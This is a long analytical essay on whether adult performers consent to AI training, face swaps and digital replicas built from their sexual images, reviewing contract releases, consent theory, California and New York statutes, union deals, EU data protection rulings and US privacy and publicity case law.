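A person in a sexual image can agree to the sex without agreeing to its recording, to the recording without agreeing to its distribution, and to the distribution without agreeing to its use as training data. The couple in Benn's example, whose landlord filmed them with a hidden camera, had agreed to the sex but not to the recording.

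Vanessa Williams, the first Black Miss America, agreed to pose for explicit photographs at 19 but not to their distribution. O'Bryan (2024) recounts in *The Only Thing I Want is for People to Stop Seeing Me* that Williams was told the photographs would be used only for silhouettes, that nobody would be able to identify her and that they would never leave the studio. *Penthouse* published them, and she lost her title.

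US federal law lets people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images. *AB 1705* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a California bill, explains that under this law, agreeing to the creation of an image does not establish agreement to its distribution. But the right to sue does not cover commercial pornography unless it was produced through force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion, so most performers cannot use it.

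A performer can also put a video on a subscription site for subscribers to watch without agreeing to let anyone train a model on it. Training, unlike watching, might create a competitor to her.

Training a model is different from making a digital replica, which is a computer-generated likeness of a real, recognisable person that appears to perform. A model can learn from a performer's videos without reproducing her, so she might reasonably accept one use and refuse the other.

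### What a standard release gives away

According to O'Bryan, a political theorist at Stanford, porn companies typically receive an "absolute worldwide and perpetual right and license". This license usually covers every media format, "whether known now or hereafter invented". Ordinary modelling contracts can be just as broad. O'Bryan quotes a template for non-sexual photography that lets the buyer "alter and composite" the pictures without the model's approval. Read literally, such a clause would let a studio put another woman's face on a performer's body.

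People who write about consent often say that it should be informed, specific, free and revocable, and European data protection law sets similar conditions. A typical release falls short on at least three. Nobody could have told a performer who signed in 2013 about image generators that did not yet exist. A licence for every medium and every future invention is hardly specific, and the performer cannot revoke it. Whether she signed freely depends on her circumstances.

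Most contracts don't have to meet all these conditions. Someone who sells a car, for example, cannot take it back after a change of heart. O'Bryan calls this "single-issue" consent, which a person gives once and cannot withdraw. Affirmative consent must continue throughout a sexual encounter, and either person can withdraw it at any time. A release applies single-issue consent to a sexual recording, so the person who signs it cannot change their mind later.

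The release is also an agreement with one company. It may allow a studio to license a film to an AI developer, but even a broad release gives no permission to a developer who copied the film from a pirate site. In that case, neither the performer nor the studio agreed to this use.

### O'Bryan's case against permanent contracts

O'Bryan argues that permanent releases violate performers' sexual autonomy, which includes control over what they communicate about their sexuality and to whom. Producers sell a performer's desire as real, and many viewers believe it, so a pornographic video communicates something about her sexuality. If she stops consenting and the video stays online, it still communicates this to strangers when she no longer wants it to. O'Bryan points out that the law no longer treats marriage as permanent consent to sex, and asks why a modelling contract should be permanent consent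 to this communication.

Mia Khalifa worked in porn for about three months when she was 21 and earned $12,000. Pornhub has over 3,800 videos tagged with her name, mostly copies of the original 12. The company that owns her videos runs a website that posts updates as if she had written them. She has said that no amount of money would make it worth it. Crissy Moran left the industry in 2006, and ten years later a website was still charging fees and posting as "the real Crissy". She was entitled to royalties but tore up the cheques.

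These cases show how much harm a permanent release can do, but we can't tell from them how many performers regret signing one. O'Bryan also quotes a performer who agreed that porn felt like "a life sentence" but did not think this was necessarily bad.

One objection is that adults should be free to make whatever contracts they like. O'Bryan replies that the law already refuses to enforce contracts of bondage, citing the philosopher Debra Satz's argument that such contracts give one person power over another's decisions and weaken the capacity to make decisions at all. The comparison is strained, since a performer who signs a release can still leave the industry. O'Bryan also suggests that performers ask courts to strike down releases as unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, which does not depend on the comparison with bondage.

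O'Bryan's main remedy is to ban permanent contracts. Instead of selling the recording, a performer could license it in return for regular payments. If she withdrew consent, the producer would take the recording down and the payments would stop. Or the licence could expire every six months or every year unless she renewed it. O'Bryan wants evidence that a ban would help performers before anyone introduces one, because it might drive production underground. It could also hurt other performers, since one person's withdrawal would end her scene partner's income from the same video.

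O'Bryan was writing about distribution, and her remedy would work less well for AI training. It could stop a studio from licensing a film to developers after the performer withdrew, but it could not easily remove her from models already trained on it. Her argument fits digital replicas better than other uses of AI, because a replica is used to communicate in a performer's name, much as Khalifa's website is. When a model blends thousands of people into one body, viewers do not connect the result with any one of them, so it communicates nothing about any individual.

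### Rights in technology nobody had invented

Stephen Casper, who researches deepfakes at MIT, makes an argument that does not depend on whether performers can be recognised. He told MIT Technology Review that training on porn that consenting adults made ten years ago would be ethically murky, even if US courts decide that training is fair use, an exception to copyright. The performers had reasonable expectations about what they were creating and how people would use it, and Casper thinks there is "a legitimate sense" in which a use that ignores those expectations is non-consensual. Jennifer, the former performer, made a similar point when she called the risks of AI "retroactively placed".

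One reply is that an adult who sold all rights sold this one too. Contracts mention future technology because nobody can list it in advance. Both sides take a risk, and a performer who would have kept her fee if the film had flopped cannot reopen the deal just because the film later became valuable in a new way.

Silverstein, the adult industry lawyer, told Klein that these clauses seemed fairly harmless when producers were moving from VHS to DVD. A DVD showed viewers the same scene as the tape, whereas training helps a program create new scenes that could replace the performer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* (2024) analysed a California bill about digital replicas in contracts for personal or professional services. The committee similarly concluded that the parties had probably not expected a general clause about a "simulated" likeness to make the performer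 obsolete.

For old recordings, Casper's argument is the more convincing one. It is much more natural to read a clause about new technology as covering new ways to show a film than as covering every possible use of it. But the argument is weaker for newer contracts, because someone who signs an all-rights release today knows that AI training exists, and a studio can fairly say that she could have asked for an exception. Salon reports that Nina Nova, a porn performer in Las Vegas, and her friends now "double, triple check" their contracts for clauses that would give away their likeness for AI.

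Their caution may not be enough if the technology keeps changing. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers, none of them adult performers. Almost all wanted companies to ask before training a model on their work, but some said their answer would depend on what AI could do. One programmer was fairly comfortable with companies using his code because the tools were still weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they improved enough to threaten his job prospects. Kyi and colleagues conclude that asking for consent only once, at the start, may harm workers later.

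Some interviewees agreed with the reply to Casper. A freelance creative writer felt that her work belonged to whoever had paid for it, and she did not really mind if they trained a model on it, though she worried about the day when AI could write a convincing novel. Others were relaxed about training on what they had made for an employer but would have been angry about training on their personal projects. A porn scene is hard to place in either category, because the performer made it for money but it shows her own body.

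The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and a freelancing site, so the interviews are better evidence of how workers reason than of how many hold each view.

### New contract rules mostly cover replicas

California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, which a bill called AB 2602 created, makes some contract clauses about digital replicas unenforceable. Three things must all be true of the clause:

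- It allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not give a reasonably specific description of how the company will use the replica. (The company can skip the description if the uses fit the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.)
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the law requires.

Under this law, a clause that clearly describes the replica's uses still binds a performer who had no lawyer. The law covers only replicas that are "readily identifiable" as the person, and it does not restrict training. It applies to new replica performances from 1 January 2025, whatever the date of the contract, so it seems to cover releases signed before then. Its wording does not exclude adult performers.

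The original version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024) would have covered contract clauses that let a company train generative AI on someone's voice and likeness. It would have applied retroactively and required companies to tell people that such clauses in their contracts were unenforceable. Legislators removed the retroactive part after the state's Chamber of Commerce objected to it. The final law also lacks the provision on training.

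The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) sets almost the same rule. It applies to simulations that an ordinary person could not readily tell from the real voice or likeness, and it does not cover training either.

SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, won terms on AI from the Hollywood studios in the contract that ended its 2023 strike. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), an employer owns the replica it makes of an actor but cannot use it without the actor's consent. A separate rule, described in SAG-AFTRA's summary of the contract, covers characters that AI invents. A producer who prompts the AI with an actor's name and features needs the actor's consent if the character has recognisably the same eyes, ears, nose or mouth, but the rule lists no part of the body below the neck.

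SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, put off the issue of AI training. In answers to members' questions, it said it could return to the subject if the courts and the Copyright Office found that training requires consent. It also confirmed that a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica, which makes that consent much less free.

Actors ratified a new four-year contract in June 2026, with more than 90% of votes in favour but only about 19% of eligible members voting (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Producers may no longer use replicas to replace striking actors, and they need an "articulable business reason" to scan someone, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the actors' deal focused on likeness, voice and synthetic performances, while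 the writers' deal addressed training.

The union's contract is with Hollywood, so it does not directly help adult performers, but it did inspire Lustery's new clause. According to 404 Media's headline, Lustery promises not to train AI on performers, but the clause itself covers only using AI to replace them or create extra content. That would rule out most of what performers fear Lustery itself might do, but it would not obviously stop the site from training software for another purpose, and it does not bind anyone who copies Lustery's videos.

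The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) defines consent to sexual deepfakes more strictly, as a signed agreement in plain language with a general description of the material. The person who signs can cancel it within three business days, unless she had at least 72 hours to review the terms or her representative approved the agreement in writing. This is closer to informed, specific and revocable consent than a standard release is. But the law seems to have been written for the person whose face is used. It covers, among other things, presenting "the nude body parts of another human being" as those of the person portrayed, and in a face swap that other human being is the performer.

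### What California will ask of adult sites

AB 1705, another California law, is about consent to appear on a website. Silverstein (2026), in *California AB 1705*, says it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers sites that ask users for sexually explicit material or let them upload it. Users can be companies, so he advises sites to also check what studios send them.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1705* (2026) reproduces, requires the uploader to certify under penalty of perjury that everyone depicted was an adult when the material was made, consented to being depicted, and consents to the upload. The site must verify the uploader's email address, keep the statement for at least seven years, and take reasonable care to exclude material that doesn't meet these conditions. Someone depicted without consent can sue the site or the uploader for their actual losses or up to $75,000 per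 violation, whichever is greater, and each day the material stays up is a separate violation.

The law therefore treats permission to record and permission to distribute as separate. It does not mention training. It also does not give a performer the right to withdraw her consent later, because the test is whether she consented when the material was uploaded, so it would not help Khalifa remove the videos her old contract allows.

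It also relies on the uploader's word. An abusive ex-partner can sign a false statement, and the site only has to confirm that his email address works. He risks a perjury charge and a $1,000 fine, and the site may still be liable if it ignored warning signs.

AB 1705 might help performers whose bodies appear in face swaps. The federal Take It Down Act protects an "identifiable individual", someone whose face, likeness or distinguishing mark is visible. AB 1705 protects people depicted nude or in sexual acts without their consent, and its definition does not require them to be recognisable. It also covers digitally altered images. A performer whose face has been replaced could argue that she is still depicted in the scene and never consented to the upload of the altered version. No court has tested this reading, and it would probably not extend to a generated body that shows no particular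 person.

In XBIZ's *California Legislature Passes Stricter UGC Rules for Adult Sites* (2026), adult industry lawyers Silverstein and Lawrence Walters say the law goes well beyond the federal requirement to keep records of performers' ages. Both think sites will not need new statements for videos already online but must still take care that those videos comply. Silverstein expects the cost to fall hardest on smaller sites.

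### Footage made without valid consent

A person forced to have sex on camera has given none of the four permissions. A person deceived about where the video will appear may have agreed to the filming but has not validly agreed to the distribution. A signed release does not fix either problem, and a developer who trains on the footage cannot rely on the release.

Such footage has reached large commercial sites. A letter supporting AB 1705 from the University of San Diego (2026) says Pornhub's owner admitted it had profited from sex trafficking, after an investigative report and threats from Visa and Mastercard to cut it off. Another letter from the university says the site then promised to make sure everyone shown had consented to both the sexual acts and the upload. The letters are not neutral, since they argue for a bill, but the reforms they describe imply that the site had not been checking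 consent properly.

A developer who collected material from such a site before the reforms could easily have collected recordings of crimes. How often that happened is unknown. The dataset audits described earlier did not search for adults who had been coerced or deceived, and a video of them can look exactly like one that everyone agreed to make.

### Can a performer's consent be free?

Some feminists argue that consent in pornography is compromised from the start. On this view, a signature is weak evidence of consent if the performer signed because she was poor, because a manager controlled her or because earlier abuse had taught her not to refuse. O'Bryan notes that almost every theory of consent considers what alternatives a person had. The main exception may be that of Thomas Hobbes, who held that consent given to avoid death is still consent. O'Bryan also describes a performer who felt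 that her production company owned her and began signing agreements without fully understanding them.

Another version of the argument starts from the claim by philosophers such as Rae Langton that pornography silences women. If it teaches men that a woman who says no does not mean it, her refusal stops working as a refusal, and her agreement is then weaker evidence of what she wants.

Many sex workers reply that sex work is work. Most people take jobs because they need money, and few of us conclude that a cleaner or a miner cannot consent to a contract. The interviews by Kyi and colleagues give this reply some support. A software engineer at a large company said that the company could do whatever it wanted with his team's code, so the team could not really stop it from training AI on that code. If financial pressure alone made consent invalid, his would be invalid too.

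A critic can answer that sex is different, and that pressure we tolerate in an office is intolerable when the job is sex. Performers cannot easily dismiss this, since many of them also treat sexual images as special when they object to deepfakes. O'Bryan thinks a person can believe that sex work is work and still want special rules for sexual recordings, because every occupation has its own rules, such as strength tests for firefighters.

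The workers trying to unionise the Nevada brothel accept that they have less power than their managers, and want to remedy this through collective bargaining. Jetson told reporters that they "need the right to reject unfair clauses", and says the brothel has fired seven workers since the union drive began. Genevieve Dahl, one of those fired, never shows her face in her online advertising and fears that the brothel could use AI to add a face. If a worker would lose her job for objecting to a contract, her accepting it is weak evidence that she freely agreed, whether or not the job involves sex.

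Sex workers and critics of pornography can agree that a release signed for an old recording did not authorise AI training. The workers' reason is that nobody asked the performer about AI, while the critics doubt that she signed freely. They disagree about a future contract that explicitly covers AI training, pays for it and lets the performer withdraw. The brothel workers might well sign such a contract if they had negotiated it. But better terms for using the film would not solve the problem for someone who thinks the performer never validly consented to the filming.

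## Does data protection law cover them?

A release binds only the people who signed it, so it gives a performer no claim against a developer who copied her film from the web. Data protection rights do not depend on a contract. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against organisations that handle information about them, including ones they have never heard of.

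The GDPR leaves out some of the people who misuse performers' pictures. It exempts purely personal or household activity, so it probably doesn't cover a man who swaps a face at home and shows nobody the result. It covers any company established in the EU, wherever the people in the pictures live, but companies elsewhere only when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American developer that sells an image generator in Europe could argue that the GDPR doesn't cover training it in California.

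A regulator would then ask whether the picture is information about the performer, whether it is sensitive, and what justification the developer has for using it.

### Three pictures

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information counts as personal data if it is about someone whose identity is known or could be worked out. The regulation calls that person, who must be alive, the data subject. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage, regulators should consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify her, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. If nobody could reasonably identify her, the picture is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply. A material connection is therefore not enough to make someone a data subject, and many depicted people do not qualify.

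A film still captioned with a performer's stage name is personal data even if the developer never learns her legal name, because the stage name distinguishes her from everyone else.

An uncaptioned picture of a tattooed back is probably personal data too. Fans recognise performers by their tattoos, and Recital 26 covers identification by other people as well as by the developer.

A cropped torso with no face, marks or caption is the hardest case. In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a similar problem in *EDPS v SRB*. The SRB, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the accountants Deloitte. The court held that data treated this way is not personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may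 have no realistic way to identify the people (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that it defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

The torso could therefore be personal data for one company but not for another. Takedown Piracy, which fingerprints videos, might match the frame to a film with a named cast. A developer with only the cropped file might be unable to make that match.

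But few developers start with only the cropped file. They usually collect a picture from a web address together with the text around it, and a link in a dataset like CommonPool can lead back to a performer's own page. The Court also held that an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether it could identify them when it collected the data. If the same reasoning applies to web scraping, a developer who took a picture from a page that named the performer could not escape that duty by cropping the picture afterwards.

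Under Article 11, a company that cannot tell whose data it holds may refuse most requests, unless the person supplies extra information that makes identification possible. A performer who is sure that a torso is hers could send the original scene, but she would be giving her name and more sexual footage to the company she is complaining about.

### Is it data about her sex life?

Article 9 prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, including data about a person's sex life, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. One could object that a porn scene is a performance and reveals no more about the performer's sex life than a murder scene does about an actor's criminal record. Many performers would like others to see their work as a performance.

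The Court's approach makes this objection hard to sustain. *Russmedia*, which it decided in December 2025, concerned a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. The Court held that Article 9 covers even data that reveals someone's sex life indirectly, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains. If a false claim that a woman sells sex is sensitive data, a recording of her having sex very probably is too. The answer is less clear for a nude picture with no sexual content, since people also take such pictures for art or medicine.

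The Court had already considered how Article 9 applies to bulk collection in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole collection when even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Read literally, this would make almost any unfiltered scrape of the web unlawful. A developer could reply that software can separate out sexual pictures, as LAION's did when it tagged them, but would then have to explain why it kept them.

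### Did she make it public herself?

One exception to Article 9 covers data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". In the same case, the Court read this exception narrowly, asking whether the person had intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. For social network users, that meant deliberately choosing to open it to an unlimited number of people. The fact that a picture is on the open web is therefore not enough, because someone else may have posted it.

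| How the picture reached the web | Did the performer make it public? |
|---|---|
| She posted it on an open page | Probably |
| She sold it to subscribers | Doubtful |
| A studio released it under her contract | Arguable |
| A pirate copied it from a paid site | No |
| A former partner or a thief leaked it | No |

The subscription case could go either way. Any adult with a bank card can subscribe, so a developer could argue that subscribers are the general public, just as cinema audiences are. But a price and a login limit who can watch, and many performers choose a paid site because of those limits. A performer in a studio film agreed to publication, but someone else published it. A developer could argue that her signature is the affirmative action the Court requires.

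The exception covers only people who chose to make their own data public. If a performer posts a scene on an open page, that does not show that her scene partner made his data public.

A second Meta case limits the exception further. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. In October 2024 the Court held that this did not allow Meta to target advertising at him using data about his orientation gathered elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a performer who posts a free trailer has not made the full scene public. A pirated copy of the trailer is a harder case, because it contains only what she chose to show everyone.

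Even if she did make a scene public, that alone does not allow a developer to train on it. The exception lifts only the prohibition in Article 9, and the developer still needs one of the justifications in Article 6.

### What justification could a developer claim?

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data, including consent, a contract with the data subject, and legitimate interests. A developer that scraped the web has neither consent from the people in the pictures nor a contract with them, so in practice it has to rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how the three-part test for legitimate interests applies to AI. A developer has to pass all three parts. The Board brings together the national regulators, and its opinion guides them without deciding individual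 cases.

1. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative.
2. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest, with no less intrusive way of doing so.
3. The interests and rights of the data subjects must not outweigh its own.

The maker of a nudification app should fail at the first step, because nobody has a lawful interest in building a prohibited product. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that EU legislators approved a ban on such apps in June 2026.

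The developer of a general image model is more likely to have trouble with the second. If it blocks sexual images, it will struggle to explain why it needed sexual pictures for training. It could argue that nude bodies teach a model anatomy, but the evidence for that is weak. A company making a lawful generator of adult images has a stronger case for needing them, though it would have to explain why it couldn't use pictures of performers who had agreed.

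In the third step, regulators consider how sensitive the data is, where it came from, and whether people could reasonably expect this use. For the EDPB, that expectation depends partly on whether people know their data is online. Jennifer did not know about the copy of her old video that she later found through a facial recognition program. Regulators judge what people could expect when the developer collected the data, which may be years after filming. This favours performers whose pictures developers scraped before image generators were well known, but helps less with material that a performer posts openly today.

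The EDPB also suggests safeguards that could tip the balance in the developer's favour. These include excluding websites whose subject matter makes them particularly intrusive, obeying machine-readable refusals, and leaving time between collection and training for people to object. Another is an opt-out list, which people join by giving information that identifies them on particular sites. A performer who hides her legal name might find joining the list as risky as using the platform reporting forms that already deter sex workers.

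Courts may be more lenient with developers. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. But Meta had told those users in advance and given them a way to object, and a scraper normally does neither.

The EDPB expressly left Article 9 out of its analysis. A developer with a convincing legitimate interest would therefore still need an exception under that article before using sexual pictures.

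### When does the model itself hold her data?

If a regulator finds that a developer used a performer's pictures unlawfully, the performer can ask for their erasure under Article 17. Deleting the picture files is fairly simple, but applying the right to the finished model is harder, because Article 17 covers the model only if it still contains personal data about her.

The EDPB treats some models as personal data because of what they are designed to do. Its example is a model further trained on one person's voice recordings to mimic their voice. A personalised model of a performer closely fits that description, so she can ask for it to be deleted even if it contains no exact copy of a photograph.

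For other models, the EDPB asks how likely it is that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data, or obtain it through ordinary requests. A developer can call the model anonymous only if both likelihoods are insignificant for every data subject. Early Stable Diffusion would have struggled to meet that standard, since *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered near-copies of some of its training pictures, many showing recognisable people. Such copies were rare, but the people in them faced a real risk of having their data extracted.

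Even so, the model did not necessarily hold data about everyone in the training set. If a performer's pictures left neither a near-copy nor a likeness in the model, she could prove that a developer trained on her scene and still have nothing there to erase.

The EDPB accepts that if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, provided that running it involves no personal data. The earlier breach should then not affect the model's use. Regulators could still punish the training. They can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model. But they must keep the penalty proportionate and may let the company retrain the model instead.

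The GDPR covers a performer only while she is identifiable. This limit is defensible because data protection law protects people from the misuse of information about them, and a model that reveals nothing about her no longer poses that risk. But she may object that the developer used her body to build a product. A developer that makes her unidentifiable by blending in enough other people may be able to keep that product despite her objection.

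### What *Russmedia* requires of websites

The advertisement in *Russmedia* appeared on a Romanian marketplace on 1 August 2018. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an unidentified person had used the woman's photographs and telephone number without her consent. The company removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had copied it and kept it online.

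Under the older approach, removing the advertisement quickly would usually have protected the marketplace. The Court of Justice of the EU (2025) held that the marketplace was a controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, even though a user had placed the advertisement. A controller has to prevent unlawful publication as well as respond to it. The marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before they appear, and check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person shown has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying, and it cannot avoid these duties by relying on the exemption for companies that merely host other people's content.

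EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that lawyers disagree about how far this extends beyond marketplaces. If it covers sites that host sexual videos or share personalised models, those sites would have to check consent before publication. That would help performers whose bodies appear in face swaps, provided the performers are identifiable. The duty to prevent copying could also matter for AI, because scrapers copy pictures from sites whose operators may not have tried hard to stop them.

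The ruling could also hurt sex workers. A woman advertising her own services may now have to prove that she is the person in the photographs, and some of the workers AlgorithmWatch interviewed had good reason to keep their identity from platforms. A site might decide it is cheaper to ban such advertisements.

### What the EU is changing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part that amends the GDPR is still a proposal.

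The Commission wanted the GDPR to recognise explicitly that a company can train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests. Member states resisted at first, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* covers a draft from April 2026 that rejected the idea. On 21 October, the member states accepted it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the agreed position.

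According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), people would keep the right to object to the use of their data for AI. Training data could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If that were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The definition of personal data would not change, but a new article would add the approach of *EDPS v SRB* to the GDPR.

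noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the plan "digital expropriation". The group, which Schrems founded, argues that companies' interests would now automatically outweigh people's rights. KIberblick disagrees that the change is so drastic, because the balancing test is part of the legitimate-interests rule and would remain. On that reading, member states want to settle a disputed practice in developers' favour without removing every limit on it.

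For performers, the most important word in the new exception would be "incidentally". A developer that gathered pornography while scraping the whole web could probably use the exception, but one that collected it on purpose could not. A company that scraped everything and never checked for sexual pictures might claim never to have found any, so much would depend on how thoroughly regulators expected it to check.

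The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can't begin until then. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the two members leading the work disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand refuses to compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

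The package could also affect whether performers can find out what data a company holds about them. Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation for their personal data. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. A performer could send one to a developer, but under the member states' text, companies could more easily refuse requests they considered unfounded or excessive.

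The AI Act gives a performer a weaker source of information. Developers of general-purpose models, which can include large image generators, must publish a summary of their training data. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the Commission's template, they name their main public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10%. The performer might see that a developer used a large porn site where her films appear. Her own small website would probably not be on the list, and the summary does not identify individual pictures.

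### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have passed their own, and these typically exempt publicly available information. California's law, for example, exempts information if a business reasonably believes that the person or widely distributed media lawfully made it available to the general public. The GDPR has no such general exemption, so a performer's openly posted pictures have some protection in Europe that they lack in California.

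The exemption has limits that could help performers. Pirating a film does not make it lawfully available, though a developer might reasonably believe that a copy was legitimate. California's exemption also covers information that the person disclosed to someone else without restricting it to a specific audience. A performer could argue that her subscribers are such an audience. Even if she is right, she usually cannot sue under this law, because only public authorities can enforce it except in the case of some data breaches.

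California has also moved closer to the EDPB's view of trained models. A 2024 amendment recognises that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. As in Europe, this helps someone whose name or likeness the model can reproduce, but does little for a performer whose pictures were used in training and cannot be reproduced.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) is stronger in one respect, because individuals can sue under it, claiming $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A company needs written consent before collecting a biometric identifier, which the Act defines as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The definition does not mention the rest of the body, and it expressly excludes photographs, descriptions of tattoos, and physical descriptions such as height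 and weight. Tattoos and build are among the features fans use to recognise a performer without seeing her face.

Courts have allowed claims over face measurements that software took from photographs, even though photographs themselves are excluded. A performer whose face is replaced in a video could argue that she has a claim too, since the software has to locate and measure her face before covering it. Her claim might still fail, because in 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held that face measurements count only if they can identify someone, and a program can replace a face without knowing whose it is.

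## Can they claim a body without a face as their likeness?

Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness or other marks of identity. A performer can sue under this right herself, even if she isn't famous, whereas California's privacy law usually doesn't let individuals sue.

In *Maloney v. T3Media, Inc* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, listed what a plaintiff must show under California law: that the defendant used her identity, that he took her name or likeness to his own advantage, that she did not consent, and that she was injured. California also has a publicity statute, under which the use must be knowing and directly connected to selling or advertising something. A plaintiff who wins under the statute gets at least $750, even if she can prove no loss (*KNB Enterprises v.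 Matthews*, California Court of Appeal, 2000).

A performer can usually show that she never agreed to a face swap, but has more difficulty proving the first element of a likeness claim, that the maker used her identity. If nobody can tell who she is, a court is likely to find that the maker used only her body.

### Recognising someone from behind

On the Fourth of July weekend in 1977, Susan Cohen and her four-year-old daughter were bathing in a stream on a friend's land in Woodstock, New York. A photographer took a nude picture of them from behind, without permission, and sold it to a company that used it in magazines to advertise a cellulite treatment. Cohen's husband recognised them while leafing through one of the magazines.

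In 1984 the New York Court of Appeals let a jury decide whether two people, the Cohens, could be identified from a picture that did not show their faces, which the defendants had argued was impossible. The court held that New York's privacy statute protects a person's identity, so the person must be recognisable from the picture itself, but the face need not show. Someone who knew the Cohens might recognise their hair, bone structure, body contours, height and posture. A hand or a foot with no identifying features would not be enough.

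The husband had been at the stream and chased the photographer away. The defendants said this tainted his evidence, because he already knew the photograph existed. The court replied that he could also have recognised his family from the picture.

Silverman, concurring in the lower court's decision in *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc*, asked only whether the plaintiff could recognise herself. New York's privacy statute protects a person's feelings, which a picture can hurt even if nobody else knows who is in it, whereas recognition by others matters in defamation law because that law protects reputation. The Court of Appeals said that self-recognition "might be sufficient" but did not decide the point, because neither plaintiff had given evidence of recognising herself.

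### A driver known by his car

In 1970 a tobacco company made a television commercial from a stock photograph of racing cars. Lothar Motschenbacher, a professional driver, was driving the car in the foreground, but his features were not visible. The advertisers changed his number from 11 to 71, added a spoiler with the cigarette's name on it, and gave him a speech balloon praising the taste. They kept the red paint, as well as the thin white pinstripe and oval number background that only his cars had.

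In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1974), the Ninth Circuit agreed that the driver himself was unrecognisable. But several viewers had recognised the car at once, and some people had inferred that Motschenbacher was driving it. The court held that changing the car's number did not rule out identification, so it sent the case back for trial.

Other drivers have been less successful. In *Branson v. Fawcett Publications* (1954), a part-time racer sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Illinois over a magazine photograph of his overturned car. The judge accepted that he was inside the car but ruled against him because the picture mainly showed its underside, with no identifying marks. Loeb & Loeb's *Brill v. The Walt Disney Company* (2010) describes a racing driver's claim that the cartoon car Lightning McQueen resembled his own. The claim failed because a car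 with no driver does not suggest any particular driver.

### With a tattoo, without one, and with it erased

A performer with a well-known tattoo is in much the same position as Motschenbacher. Her fans could testify that they recognised her, as viewers of the commercial did for him. The celebrity's face misleads viewers about who is performing, but the false number on Motschenbacher's car was misleading too.

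A performer without distinguishing marks would have to rely on *Cohen*. A face swap preserves her build and posture and, in a video, the way she moves. A former scene partner or long-standing subscriber might recognise her, though a defendant could reasonably ask how a subscriber tells one performer's back from another's. If no one else recognises her body, she needs the rule that Justice Silverman proposed.

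Jennifer recognised her old video partly by its garish background. *Motschenbacher* suggests that objects around a person can help identify them, but this background would identify Jennifer only to someone who had seen the original video.

A digital fingerprint could prove that the footage is hers, but that would not be enough. Branson lost even though the judge accepted that he was in the car, because he was not identifiable in the photograph.

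If the maker erases a performer's tattoo, the performer has to rely on whatever marks remain. Motschenbacher could do this because the advertisers had altered only one of his. A more careful editor could leave a performer with as little to rely on as Branson had. This is perverse, because someone who erases a tattoo to avoid being caught knows that the body belongs to somebody.

Klein writes in MIT Technology Review that such edits make it impossible to identify a performer "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard for criminal trials, whereas a performer bringing a civil claim has to show only that her case is more likely true than not. Her prospects may therefore be a little better than the phrase implies.

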